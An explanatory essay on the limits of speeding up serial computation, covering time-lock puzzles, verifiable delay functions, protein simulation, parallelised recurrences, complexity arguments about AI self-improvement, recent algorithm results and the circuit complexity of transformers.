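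Factoring n would make the squarings unnecessary, and unlike squaring, it can be divided efficiently among many machines. In September 2026 Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used the AI model Claude to help factor an 896-bit challenge number of this kind in about ten days on thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Someone with enough hardware could therefore solve a time-lock puzzle with an n that small in about ten days. Factoring gets much harder as n grows, and nobody has publicly factored a 2,048-bit number of this kind. Larger numbers may be less safe than this suggests, though. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies did not name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread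 threat. *Digital security* (Gongora) reports that the head of the security company Cloudflare, whom AI companies had briefed, advised people to assume that the discoveries affect anything using RSA, the encryption method that relies on such numbers.

### Delays that rely on nobody being much faster

A *verifiable delay function* is a calculation that takes a set number of steps in sequence, no matter how many processors are used, and whose result anyone can check quickly. *Verifiable delay functions* (Boneh) explains its use in lotteries. Suppose every participant posts a random number and the numbers together determine the winner. The last person to post can try many numbers privately and choose one that wins. A delay function prevents this if the winner depends on its output for all the posted numbers and computing that output takes longer than the time allowed for posting, because the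 last person then has to choose without knowing the outcome.

The usual choice is again repeated squaring, with a way of checking the result that Benjamin Wesolowski published in 2018. The prover, who did the squarings, claims that x raised to the power 2ᵗ is y. The checker picks a random prime ℓ. Dividing 2ᵗ by ℓ gives a quotient q and a remainder r, and the prover sends π, which is x raised to the power q. The checker then only has to confirm that π^ℓ × x^r equals y. In the small example with n = 77, x = 2 and t = 10, choosing ℓ = 7 gives a quotient of 146 and a remainder of 2. The prover sends 53, the remainder when 2¹⁴⁶ is divided by 77. Dividing 53⁷ by 77 leaves 4, and 4 × 2² is 16, as claimed. The checker can find r without doing the t squarings, because ℓ is small and its arithmetic is public.

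The delay protects the lottery only if no cheat has a much faster machine. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (2026) shows that if the fastest attacker is ρ times as fast as the reference machine, a delay that takes the reference machine T seconds is guaranteed to last only T/ρ seconds. Cryptography does not provide a value for ρ. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) gives 10 as a reasonable estimate, based on records for running ordinary processors above their rated speed. Cryptophage's hardware was 20 times as fast as Fabrot's PC, so a margin of 10 over an ordinary PC would already have been too small. Boneh reports that the cryptocurrency network Ethereum was likely to use 100, which means a posting period of 10 minutes would require a delay of 1,000 minutes for honest participants.

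Ethereum later tried to lower the ratio by giving honest participants fast special-purpose chips. Its function MinRoot was designed to be simple to build in hardware, which was meant to keep any attacker's advantage below 2. A group of cryptographers found in three days a way to do part of each step in parallel, as Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues explain in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*. MinRoot repeatedly takes roots of 256-bit numbers, which means raising them to a very large power. The attack uses an old technique for computing logarithms in this kind of arithmetic. Boneh warned of a simpler case that shows why such methods can work. If a number is 3 × 5 × 7, any power of it is the product of the same powers of 3, 5 and 7, which an attacker can compute in advance.

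The attack needs 2²⁵ (about 34 million) processors and a huge memory, and the speedup depends on how quickly the processors can communicate. It is hardly practical, but it refuted the assumption that nobody could parallelise the step. Herold and colleagues concluded that cryptographers have little experience of speeding up basic calculations in such wasteful ways, and recommended against using delay functions in Ethereum for now.

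The evidence that repeated squaring cannot be sped up is better. In *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring*, Rotem and Segev (2020) proved that any algorithm that speeds up the squarings using only arithmetic on remainders, without looking at their digits, could be used to factor n. This holds even if the algorithm has polynomially many processors and can prepare beforehand. A faster method would therefore have to use the digits or factor n. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) still lists as an assumption that no faster method using the digits exists.

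### Molecular dynamics on a fast machine and on many slow ones

Cryptographers deliberately preserve long chains of steps, but researchers in molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move, would rather avoid them. The program calculates the forces on all the atoms from their positions, moves each atom a tiny distance, then calculates the forces again. Each step covers about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, because longer steps would miss the fastest vibrations of chemical bonds. Many small proteins take between a few microseconds and a few milliseconds to fold into their working shape. At 2.5 femtoseconds a step, simulating one millisecond takes 400 billion steps in sequence.

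D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built a series of computers called Anton to make each step faster. The original machine, which began work in 2008, had 512 specialised chips. It simulated about 17 microseconds a day of a standard test case of 23,558 atoms, a protein in water. The laboratory used it to simulate a millisecond of a small protein's motion, about 100 times as long as any previously published simulation. At 17 microseconds a day, a millisecond takes about two months. In 2011 the laboratory reported that 12 small proteins had folded into the shapes known from experiments, most of them several times, in simulations of between 100 microseconds and a millisecond.

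Anton 2, from 2014, simulated 85 microseconds a day of the same test case, which the laboratory put at 180 times the speed of any general-purpose computer. Each step covers 2.5 femtoseconds of simulated time, so the machine computes about 400,000 steps a second, or one every 2.5 microseconds. In that time, each chip has to receive the new positions of nearby atoms, calculate forces and pass on its results. With 512 chips, each handles about 46 atoms. With ten times as many, each would handle fewer than five and spend most of the step waiting for messages. Anton 3, from 2021, reached roughly 100 microseconds a day for systems of about a million atoms.

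Folding@home, which began at Stanford University in 2000, runs on volunteers' computers. On the standard test case, a good graphics card from 2022 simulates about 1.5 microseconds a day. A hundred thousand of them would simulate a total of 150 milliseconds a day, nearly 1,800 times as much as Anton 2, but no single simulation would advance by more than 1.5 microseconds a day.

Many short simulations can still answer some questions about slow events, because a slow event often consists mostly of waiting. A protein that takes an average of 1.5 milliseconds to fold may spend nearly all that time unfolded and then fold within a few microseconds. If the chance of folding is the same in every microsecond, a simulation lasting 40 microseconds has about a 2.6% chance of including a folding, and a thousand of them should include about 26. Many computers can therefore share the waiting, but not the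 folding itself. In 2010 Vincent Voelz and colleagues used Folding@home to study NTL9, a protein that takes about 1.5 milliseconds to fold. It folded in a few of their simulations, none of which lasted much longer than 40 microseconds, and their estimate of the folding rate agreed well with experiments.

Researchers can also join simulations that each cover only part of the event. They sort the protein shapes from all the simulations into a few hundred or thousand groups, called states. Then they count how often a protein in state A is in state B a fixed time later, say 100 nanoseconds. The result, a *Markov state model*, is a table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities for 200 nanoseconds, and multiplying that new table by itself gives them for 400. Fourteen doublings reach 1.6 milliseconds, much as pointer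 jumping reaches the end of a list.

The method assumes that the next move depends only on the present state and not on how the protein got there. If a state combines shapes that behave differently, the model can give the wrong rates. The model also leaves out states that no simulation has visited. Researchers usually deal with this by starting new simulations from rarely visited states, but each batch has to wait for the one before. A long Anton simulation assumes much less, and researchers can use the complete sequence of events it shows to test such models.

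In 2020 more than a million people ran Folding@home to study the proteins of the coronavirus, and the project simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of their motion. It found hidden pockets in the proteins where drugs might bind. For this purpose, seeing many shapes was more useful than following any one molecule for a long time.

### Predicting the shape without the motion

Biologists often want to know only a protein's final shape. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, showed in a 2020 competition that it could predict many protein structures about as accurately as experiments, usually within minutes or hours. It does this without simulating folding, by using what it learned from the known structures of other proteins and comparing the protein with related ones in other species. The comparison helps because parts of a protein that tend to change together in evolution often touch in the folded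 shape.

For this question, 400 billion steps turned out to be unnecessary. But AlphaFold 2 does not predict how fast a protein folds, which route it takes, or how long it spends in each of several shapes. A drug may depend on a pocket that is open only 1% of the time, and a single predicted structure usually does not show the pocket.

Some of these questions are also becoming answerable without a new simulation. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates thousands of likely shapes for a protein in an hour on one graphics card, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. It does not show how quickly the protein moves between them. Its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulation, so other computers had already worked through the steps. The saving comes from applying those results to new proteins, and it is less certain for proteins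 unlike those in the training data.

### Guessing the whole trajectory

A chain of steps can sometimes be shortened without changing the problem. Suppose each step of a process halves any earlier error. An error in step 950 then has almost no effect on step 1,000, because 50 halvings reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A processor can therefore find the state at step 1,000 almost exactly by starting at step 950 with an arbitrary guess and running 50 steps. Other processors can do the same for every other step at the same time. With enough processors, a billion steps take about as long as 50, though the total work is 50 times greater.

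Engineers have used related ideas for decades. In the *parareal* method, which Jacques-Louis Lions, Yvon Maday and Gabriel Turinici introduced in 2001, a rough simulation with large steps first estimates the state at the start of each slice of time. Each processor then simulates one slice accurately, starting from that estimate. The end of one slice doesn't quite match the start of the next, so the method adjusts the starting points and repeats the process. With 100 slices and five rounds, it can be at most 20 times as fast as running the accurate simulation from start to finish.

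Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, worked out when this kind of method succeeds. They write a process as sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁), where sₜ is the state after step t and fₜ is the rule for that step. The method starts with a guess for all T states. It then measures the mismatch sₜ − fₜ(sₜ₋₁) for each step, which is zero at every step only if the whole trajectory is right. To get a better guess, it replaces each rule with a linear approximation near the current guess and solves the resulting linear chain.

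A linear chain is easy to parallelise. Applying x → ax + b and then x → cx + d gives x → acx + (bc + d), which is another rule of the same kind. Processors can therefore combine the steps in pairs, as when adding a list of numbers. For a chain of T steps, this takes about log₂ T rounds for each new guess. The starting state is known exactly, so each new guess gets at least one more state right, and the method needs at most T guesses. If it needs nearly that many, going through the steps in order is faster.

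The number of guesses depends mainly on the *Lyapunov exponent* λ, which measures how fast small differences grow. After a time t, a small difference has changed by a factor of about e^(λt). If λ is negative, errors eventually shrink, and the process is called predictable. The number of guesses then grows only about as log T, and the total time as (log T)², provided that errors do not grow too much before they shrink. If λ is positive, the process is chaotic. A guess can then satisfy every rule except for a tiny mismatch at the beginning and still be completely wrong later, so the mismatches give the method little guidance.

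The authors tested this on nine chaotic systems for 30,000 steps each. They also tested an *observer* of each system, a second process that uses partial measurements of the original to reconstruct its full state. The observers are stable because the measurements keep correcting them. These are four of the nine:

| System | λ | Guesses needed | λ of observer | Guesses for observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
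| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |
| ABC | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |

The Lorenz system, a simple model of air heated from below, needed the maximum number of guesses, while its observer needed three. The sign of λ clearly separates the two groups, but its size does not rank the chaotic systems by the number of guesses they needed. Rössler's exponent is much smaller than ABC's, yet Rössler needed seven times as many guesses. Besides being stable, the observers have the advantage of receiving measurements from a system that has already gone through its 30,000 steps.

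In tests with artificial neural networks on an H100 graphics chip, the method was about ten times as fast as stepping in order when the network was predictable, and about ten times slower when it was chaotic. The method can also work on a process that passes through unstable regions, as long as the process is stable on average. In one simulation, random forces pushed a particle between two valleys. Its motion was unstable on the ridge between them, but it spent most of its time in the valleys, and the number of guesses the method needed grew more slowly than the number of steps.

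This resembles a protein moving between two shapes, but the method is far from replacing Anton. The motion of atoms in a protein and the surrounding water is chaotic, so tiny differences grow large within picoseconds. The method also uses a lot of memory. Anton's test case has 23,558 atoms, each with three coordinates and three velocities, so a full linear approximation of one time step is a table of 20 billion numbers. Gonzalez and colleagues note that approximations that use less memory need more rounds.

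The method is more useful where designers can choose the process. Some have built neural networks that stay stable throughout training, including a language model with 7 billion parameters, so that they can use it. However, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) shows that a stable nonlinear network that processes T items in order is equivalent to a stack of only about log T linear layers. A network that can run in parallel this way therefore can't carry out a long calculation in which every step matters.

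### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that, for many processes, the only general way to find out what they do is to go through about as many steps as they do. He called this *computational irreducibility*. The standard examples are rows of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

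In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. There is a shortcut for any number of steps that is a power of two. After 8 steps, for example, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 8 places away from it was black at the start. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps give the state after a million steps. Rule 30 is only slightly different. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If its left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. The pattern this produces from a single black cell looks random, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for a proof that finding the nth cell in its central column always takes at least about n units of work.

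There is firmer evidence for some rules, such as Rule 110, another of these processes. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting it is P-complete. This does not rule out smaller speedups, like the one Williams found for every long computation. Irreducibility in the strictest sense, where no time can be saved at all, is therefore too strong a claim if one allows many processors.

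Chaos is also weaker evidence of irreducibility than it seems. The rule x → 4x(1 − x), with a starting value between 0 and 1, is chaotic, and a small error roughly doubles at each step. But if the starting value is sin²θ, the value after t steps is sin²(2ᵗθ). Anyone who knows θ precisely enough can therefore go straight to the millionth step by writing θ in binary as a fraction of a turn, moving the point a million places and dropping the whole turns. This process has a shortcut even though guessing and correcting would have failed on it.

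The time-lock puzzle has the same structure. Each squaring doubles the exponent, and Euler's theorem lets one drop multiples of a certain number from the exponent, just as one drops whole turns from an angle. The only difference is that the puzzle-maker keeps that number secret. The problem may therefore not require the long chain of steps in the best known algorithm, and someone who has not found a shortcut often cannot tell whether it does.

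Even where the exact answer needs the whole chain of steps, answering a slightly different question may be just as useful. Voelz and colleagues needed a folding rate, which thousands of short simulations could give, rather than the position of every atom after 1.5 milliseconds. Weather forecasters also don't need to predict every gust of wind. The main European forecasting model took about 1,900 steps of seven and a half minutes to cover ten days. GraphCast, an AI system that Google DeepMind published in 2023, covers them in 40 steps of six hours and was more accurate on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. Chaos still limits how far ahead any model can forecast in detail.

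LCS35 allowed no such substitution, because neither an approximate answer nor the average of many attempts would have unlocked the message. Without the factors of n, the solvers could finish sooner only by doing the squarings faster.

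## How much further a faster machine gets on harder problems

People often want to use a faster processor to solve a larger problem rather than to finish the same one sooner. How much larger the problem can be depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with its size.

### Reach by rate of growth

Suppose a method takes T(n) steps on a problem of size n. A machine k times as fast completes k times as many steps in the same time, so the largest size it can handle, m, satisfies T(m) = k × T(n). If T(n) is n^c, then m = k^(1/c) × n. A thousandfold speedup makes the largest problem 1,000 times as large if the number of steps is linear in n, about 32 times if it is quadratic and 10 times if it is cubic.

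If T(n) is 2ⁿ, then m = n + log₂ k, so the speedup adds a fixed amount to the problem size instead of multiplying it. For k = 1,000, it adds about 10. The table starts from a machine that runs for 13 days at a billion steps a second, or about 10¹⁵ steps in total.

| Steps for size n | Largest size at ordinary speed | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
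| n² | 34 million | 1.1 billion | 34 billion |
| n³ | 104,000 | 1.04 million | 10.4 million |
| 2^√n | 2,500 | 3,600 | 4,900 |
| 1.307ⁿ | 129 | 155 | 181 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 60 | 70 |

In the 2^√n row, a thousandfold speedup raises √n by 10, from 50 to 60, so n rises from 2,500 to about 3,600. The same speedup adds more to larger problems, about 2,100 if n starts at 10,000. In the last row, every thousandfold speedup adds the same 10 units, so getting from 50 to 100 would take a machine 10¹⁵ times as fast.

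Many exponential running times come from exhaustive search, which is easy to divide among processors. Trying every setting of 50 switches means 2⁵⁰ separate checks, none of which needs the result of another. A thousand ordinary processors can each take a thousandth of the settings, and combining their answers in pairs takes ten more rounds. They finish at almost the same time as a single processor 1,000 times as fast, so serial speed has no special value on such a problem. In the time one ordinary processor needs for 50 switches, either improvement can handle only about 60.

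A faster serial machine helps most when running time grows slowly with problem size and each step depends on the one before. In repeated squaring, for example, running time grows linearly with the number of squarings, and extra machines do not help.

### The argument that complexity prevents runaway gains

Some writers expect that an AI able to design a better AI would start a rapid series of improvements, an *intelligence explosion*. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that this is unlikely, because designing minds is probably a hard problem and the work needed to solve hard problems grows much faster than their size. Naam supposes that the work grows as the square of the intelligence aimed for. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one 40% more intelligent than itself. That one could manage a further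 19%, and the series would level off at twice the intelligence of the first AI.

A simple model reproduces these figures. In it, the team has intelligence 1 and its AI has intelligence 2. Each generation of designers has the same amount of time, does work in proportion to its intelligence, and needs I² units of work to build a mind of intelligence I from scratch. The team did 4 units of work to reach 2. The AI does twice as much, 8 units, and reaches √8, or 2.83, which is 41% more than 2. The next AI does 11.3 units and reaches 3.36. The series approaches 4, because a mind of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work, just enough to build another like itself. If the work needed grows exponentially, as eᴵ, the series approaches about 3.15.

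The ceiling depends heavily on the other assumptions, even if the work required still grows with I². If each AI starts from its predecessor's finished design and has to do only the work for the difference in I², the series runs 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and grows steadily without limit, although each gain is a smaller percentage than the last. If every generation has to start from scratch but has twice the computing power of the one before, the series doubles each time: 2, 4, 8, 16.

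Naam took the quadratic scaling by analogy from computational chemistry, where the computation required by the fastest and least accurate methods grows as the square of the system's size. No theorem establishes how much computation it takes to design a mind. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, which depends on a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough to settle the matter.

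In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs a broader version of the argument but regards every premise as questionable or false. In this version, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, and any agent can solve hard tasks only at small sizes. The best agent would therefore solve problems only slightly larger than its rivals can, earn slightly greater rewards and have little more effect in the long run. The combined effect of all AIs would also be small.

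### Worst cases and typical cases

Hardness results usually concern exact answers and worst-case inputs. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns, is *NP-hard*: a polynomial-time method that solved every case exactly would give one for every problem in NP. Yet Gwern notes that researchers have solved cases with up to 85,900 towns. Planning software has solved logic problems with more than a million variables and 100 million conditions, although the best guarantee that covers every input extends to only a couple of hundred variables, even on the fastest machine in the table. Lecture notes from MIT make the same point but add that some practical problems do take these programs exponential time.

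Accepting a nearly perfect answer often saves even more. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) recounts. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be more than about 0.01% shorter. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004. The full computation used about 85 years of processor time, spread across many machines, and the route stayed the same, so a delivery company would have had no reason to wait for the proof.

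Approximation also has limits. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems the standard approximation methods already give the best guarantee possible unless P = NP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that the release also contained direct proofs for the main applications. One is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 88% of the best possible number of links, and guaranteeing more is NP-hard. This result also concerns the worst case, so a program may do much better on real networks.

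A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied to Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, particularly when it measures the average computation needed for an approximate answer. That seems right. Sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, as their complexity suggests. Problems deliberately made hard, such as time-lock puzzles, also have neither easy typical cases nor useful approximations.

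The argument has a poor record as a forecast. Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially hard, and AlphaFold 2 later predicted many folded shapes without simulating the folding. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that people who push the boundary of computationally hard problems need never fear running out of work. Gwern points out that Myhrvold's own examples of what AI could already do included Go, which is computationally hard in the same sense. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to more than 370 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

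### Rivals with the same limits

Computational complexity limits people as well as machines. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly if their imperfect methods were better than the ones evolution gave us.

Gwern adds that complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two agents whose running times grow at the same rate can still differ by orders of magnitude in speed. Better code and special hardware might let one of them handle inputs several times as large. The table shows that this reply works when running time grows as n² or n³, but if it grows as 2ⁿ, a thousandfold speed advantage only raises the largest input an agent can handle from 50 units to 60. The reply therefore depends on the earlier point that agents can often replace an exponential problem with an easier one. Gwern also argues that a powerful agent can acquire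 more computing power, but on a 2ⁿ problem a thousand times as many computers add only another 10 units.

A slight advantage may decide a contest, as when a runner wins by a hundredth of a second. A delivery company with margins of only a few per cent of revenue might raise its profits a great deal by removing the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes. Gwern calculates that a chess program expected to win 94% of its games against the best human player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

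These examples are mostly contests in which the winner takes a large share, and not all situations are like that. Small advantages also take time to accumulate. An investor who gains 1% on a rival every year is only about 64% ahead after 50 years. The reply is strongest when an agent can repeat the contest many times a day.

Gwern also compares animals' brains. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat does not seem eleven times as clever as a mouse, so each extra neuron appears to add less than the one before. Yet humans have transformed the planet, so extra neurons can have very large consequences despite diminishing returns. However, brains differ in more than their number of neurons, and human success also owes much to language and accumulated culture.

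The number of minds matters too. If a human-level mind could run on a pocket computer, there might soon be billions of them, and they could change the economy completely even if none could solve a larger problem than a person can.

Gwern and Naam are partly answering different questions. Naam argues against growth that feeds on itself and accelerates. Gwern replies that such growth was never necessary, because it is enough for the improvements to end well above the human level. Most of Gwern's points support the view that AI could have enormous effects despite diminishing returns, but they are much weaker evidence that the improvements would come quickly.

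### A growth rate that turned out to be wrong

The argument from complexity also relies on growth rates, many of which are conjectures. The best-known example is *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition, such as "A or B or not C", involves at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps for n variables. The algorithm in *An Improved Exponential-Time Algorithm for k-SAT* (Paturi, Pudlák and colleagues, 2005) derives extra conditions from the given ones, then sets the variables in random order, using those conditions to fix values where it can. Later analysis brought the record down to about 1.307ⁿ, which *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026) still listed as the best in August.

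In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which is that for some fixed ε greater than zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. If the hypothesis is true, researchers might lower the base of 1.307 further, but not all the way to 1. A thousandfold speedup could then never add more than about 10/ε variables, however large the problem.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that refute the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

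2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where the O stands for a constant factor in the exponent. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, gives a slightly better time, 2^O(n/√log n), when the number of conditions is proportional to n. Relative to n, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction, so the number of variables that a thousandfold speedup adds grows without limit.

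However, √log n grows extremely slowly. Halving 1/√log n means raising n to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The new method, Anthropic's algorithm, splits the problem into parts that share variables. It then rewrites the checks that the parts agree as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is quick to compute. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that the algorithm's proven running time beats the best older algorithms only above about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. Majdoddin's improvements lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the 1.307ⁿ row of the table still describes the best guarantee for any 3-SAT problem that anyone could write down.

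Strassle extended the refutation from 3-SAT to every computation that consists of guessing an answer and checking it. If the guessing and checking take t steps on a Turing machine, an ordinary program can get the same result in 2^O(t log log t / √log t) steps. But this does not speed up every exponential problem when running time is measured against the problem's natural size. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes several network problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural way of writing such a problem as 3-SAT turns n points into about n log n variables. The new exponent is then larger than n, so the method is no faster than trying every subset of the points.

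A running time of 2^√n is also probably out of reach for general 3-SAT. Brunner and colleagues propose using the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* instead, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out any running time of the form 2^(n^(1−ε)), including 2^√n, and the new algorithms do not contradict it. Most of the lower bounds that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. For problems on flat maps, the remaining bound is close to 2^√n. One such problem is finding a round trip that visits every junction of a road network without bridges exactly once, and known algorithms solve it with an exponent proportional to √n. The 2^√n row of the table is therefore realistic for some problems.

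Impagliazzo told AFP (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that the result would have immediate consequences for almost no one outside the field. Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, said the result could allow much more efficient computing in many areas.

### Two conjectures about everyday problems

Earlier in October, an AI system had disproved two conjectures about problems that computers already solve efficiently. The first problem, *3SUM*, is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, which takes about n² steps by the textbook method. The second, *all-pairs shortest paths*, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³. For decades, researchers had sped up these methods only by factors smaller than any fixed power of n, and many assumed that no larger saving was possible.

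*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. Earlier work had shown how to convert both problems into computing selected entries of a product of two long, thin matrices. The algorithm starts from a known method for computing the whole product and leaves out the operations used only for the unwanted entries.

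These changes hardly affect the table. With the new exponents, a thousandfold speedup multiplies the size of a 3SUM problem by 31.67 instead of 31.62, and that of a shortest-paths problem by 10.004 instead of 10. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers, and would need a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers to save half.

The method may still lead to larger savings, because the same algorithm speeds up many other problems. Researchers had spent years showing how to convert 3SUM or shortest paths into some problem B, so that a faster solution to B would speed them up too. They took this as evidence that B was hard, but once somebody solved B faster, the conversions could be used as algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used them to speed up the comparison of tree-shaped data, such as RNA structures, and several other tasks.

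Other hardness conjectures have held up. The Unique Games Conjecture was one, and the proof that VP ≠ VNP, described earlier, confirmed another.

### A better algorithm or a faster machine

A better algorithm can help far more than any likely increase in speed. The determinant of a 13 × 13 matrix has more than six billion terms (NDTV, *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, 2026), but Gaussian elimination finds it with fewer than 1,000 multiplications and divisions. Someone who added up the terms one by one on a machine 1,000 times as fast could only go from 13 rows to 15 in the same time.

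For 3-SAT, cutting the running time from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ raises the largest guaranteed size in the table from 50 variables to 129, ignoring smaller factors. Reaching 129 variables by trying every choice would require a machine about 6 × 10²³ times as fast. A thousandfold speedup also adds more variables with the better algorithm, 26 instead of 10.

But the October results show that an algorithm with a better growth rate may be no faster at practical sizes. Faster hardware is more dependable, since doubling a processor's speed halves the running time of any program limited by the processor. Good algorithms are also hard to plan for. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix methods, without success.

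Computing power can now help to find algorithms as well as run them. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, using an average of about three hours of heavy computation for each one it solved. An AI developer with more computing power could therefore make more attempts in parallel. But an algorithm is much easier to copy than a fast machine, so its discoverer keeps the advantage only as long as the method stays secret and nobody else finds it.

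## Serial steps inside language models

Nearly all language models, the AI systems that write text, are *transformers*. These neural networks do most of their work in parallel and take only a fixed number of steps in sequence for each piece of text they write. A transformer can carry out a longer calculation by writing down intermediate results, called its *chain of thought*, and using them as input for what it writes next.

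### How a transformer computes

A program first divides the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the lists then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* compares the list at each position with those at earlier positions and adds in an average of them, weighted by relevance. A second operation then transforms each list separately. Each position needs only results from the layer below, so processors can work on all positions at once. The program uses the last list in the top layer to choose the next token, adds that token to the text, and runs the network again.

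Suppose a model has 64 layers. If it answers a question immediately, the answer comes after 64 layers in sequence, whether the question has ten tokens or 100,000. A longer question only adds work within each layer. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens, it feeds each one back into the bottom layer, so the longest chain of dependent steps passes through about 640,000 layers.

Training avoids this delay because the whole text already exists, so the network can process all the tokens together. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) suggested in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any design as easy to parallelise as the transformer will probably have similar limits on what it can compute in one pass.

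### Following the cups

Suppose someone puts five cups, A to E, in a row and swaps two at a time, and the task is to give the final order. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two cups gives BACDE, then swapping the second and third gives BCADE, and then swapping the first and third gives ACBDE. Following the cups this way takes one step per swap.

However, one can combine neighbouring swaps without knowing where the cups are. Together, the first two swaps above move the cup in first place to third and shift the cups in second and third place one place to the left. Combining moves in pairs, over and over, reduces 1,000 swaps to a single move in only ten rounds, so the problem is in NC¹ and is not inherently serial. But the number of layers in a transformer does not grow with the length of the input, even as slowly as log n.

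With two cups, where each move either swaps them or leaves them alone, the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. More elaborate counting works for three or four cups, and a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can do that counting. Nobody knows a constant-depth method for five. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that one can evaluate any NC¹ circuit by following a suitable sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Such a method for five cups would therefore prove that TC⁰ equals NC¹.

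### What a single pass can do

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the length of its numbers in bits grows no faster than log n for an input of n tokens. A transformer combines many positions mainly by taking weighted averages, and majority gates can add n numbers of this length in constant depth. Each layer therefore corresponds to a few levels of gates, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit with a fixed number of levels.

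Real systems use a fixed number of bits, often 16. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single pass then stays within *AC⁰*, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Some consequences of this limit do not depend on any conjecture. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long list contains an odd or even number of 1s, so such a transformer cannot follow two cups through sequences of every length. This failure has more to do with rounding than with reasoning in sequence, because 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 values, too few for an exact count up to a million.

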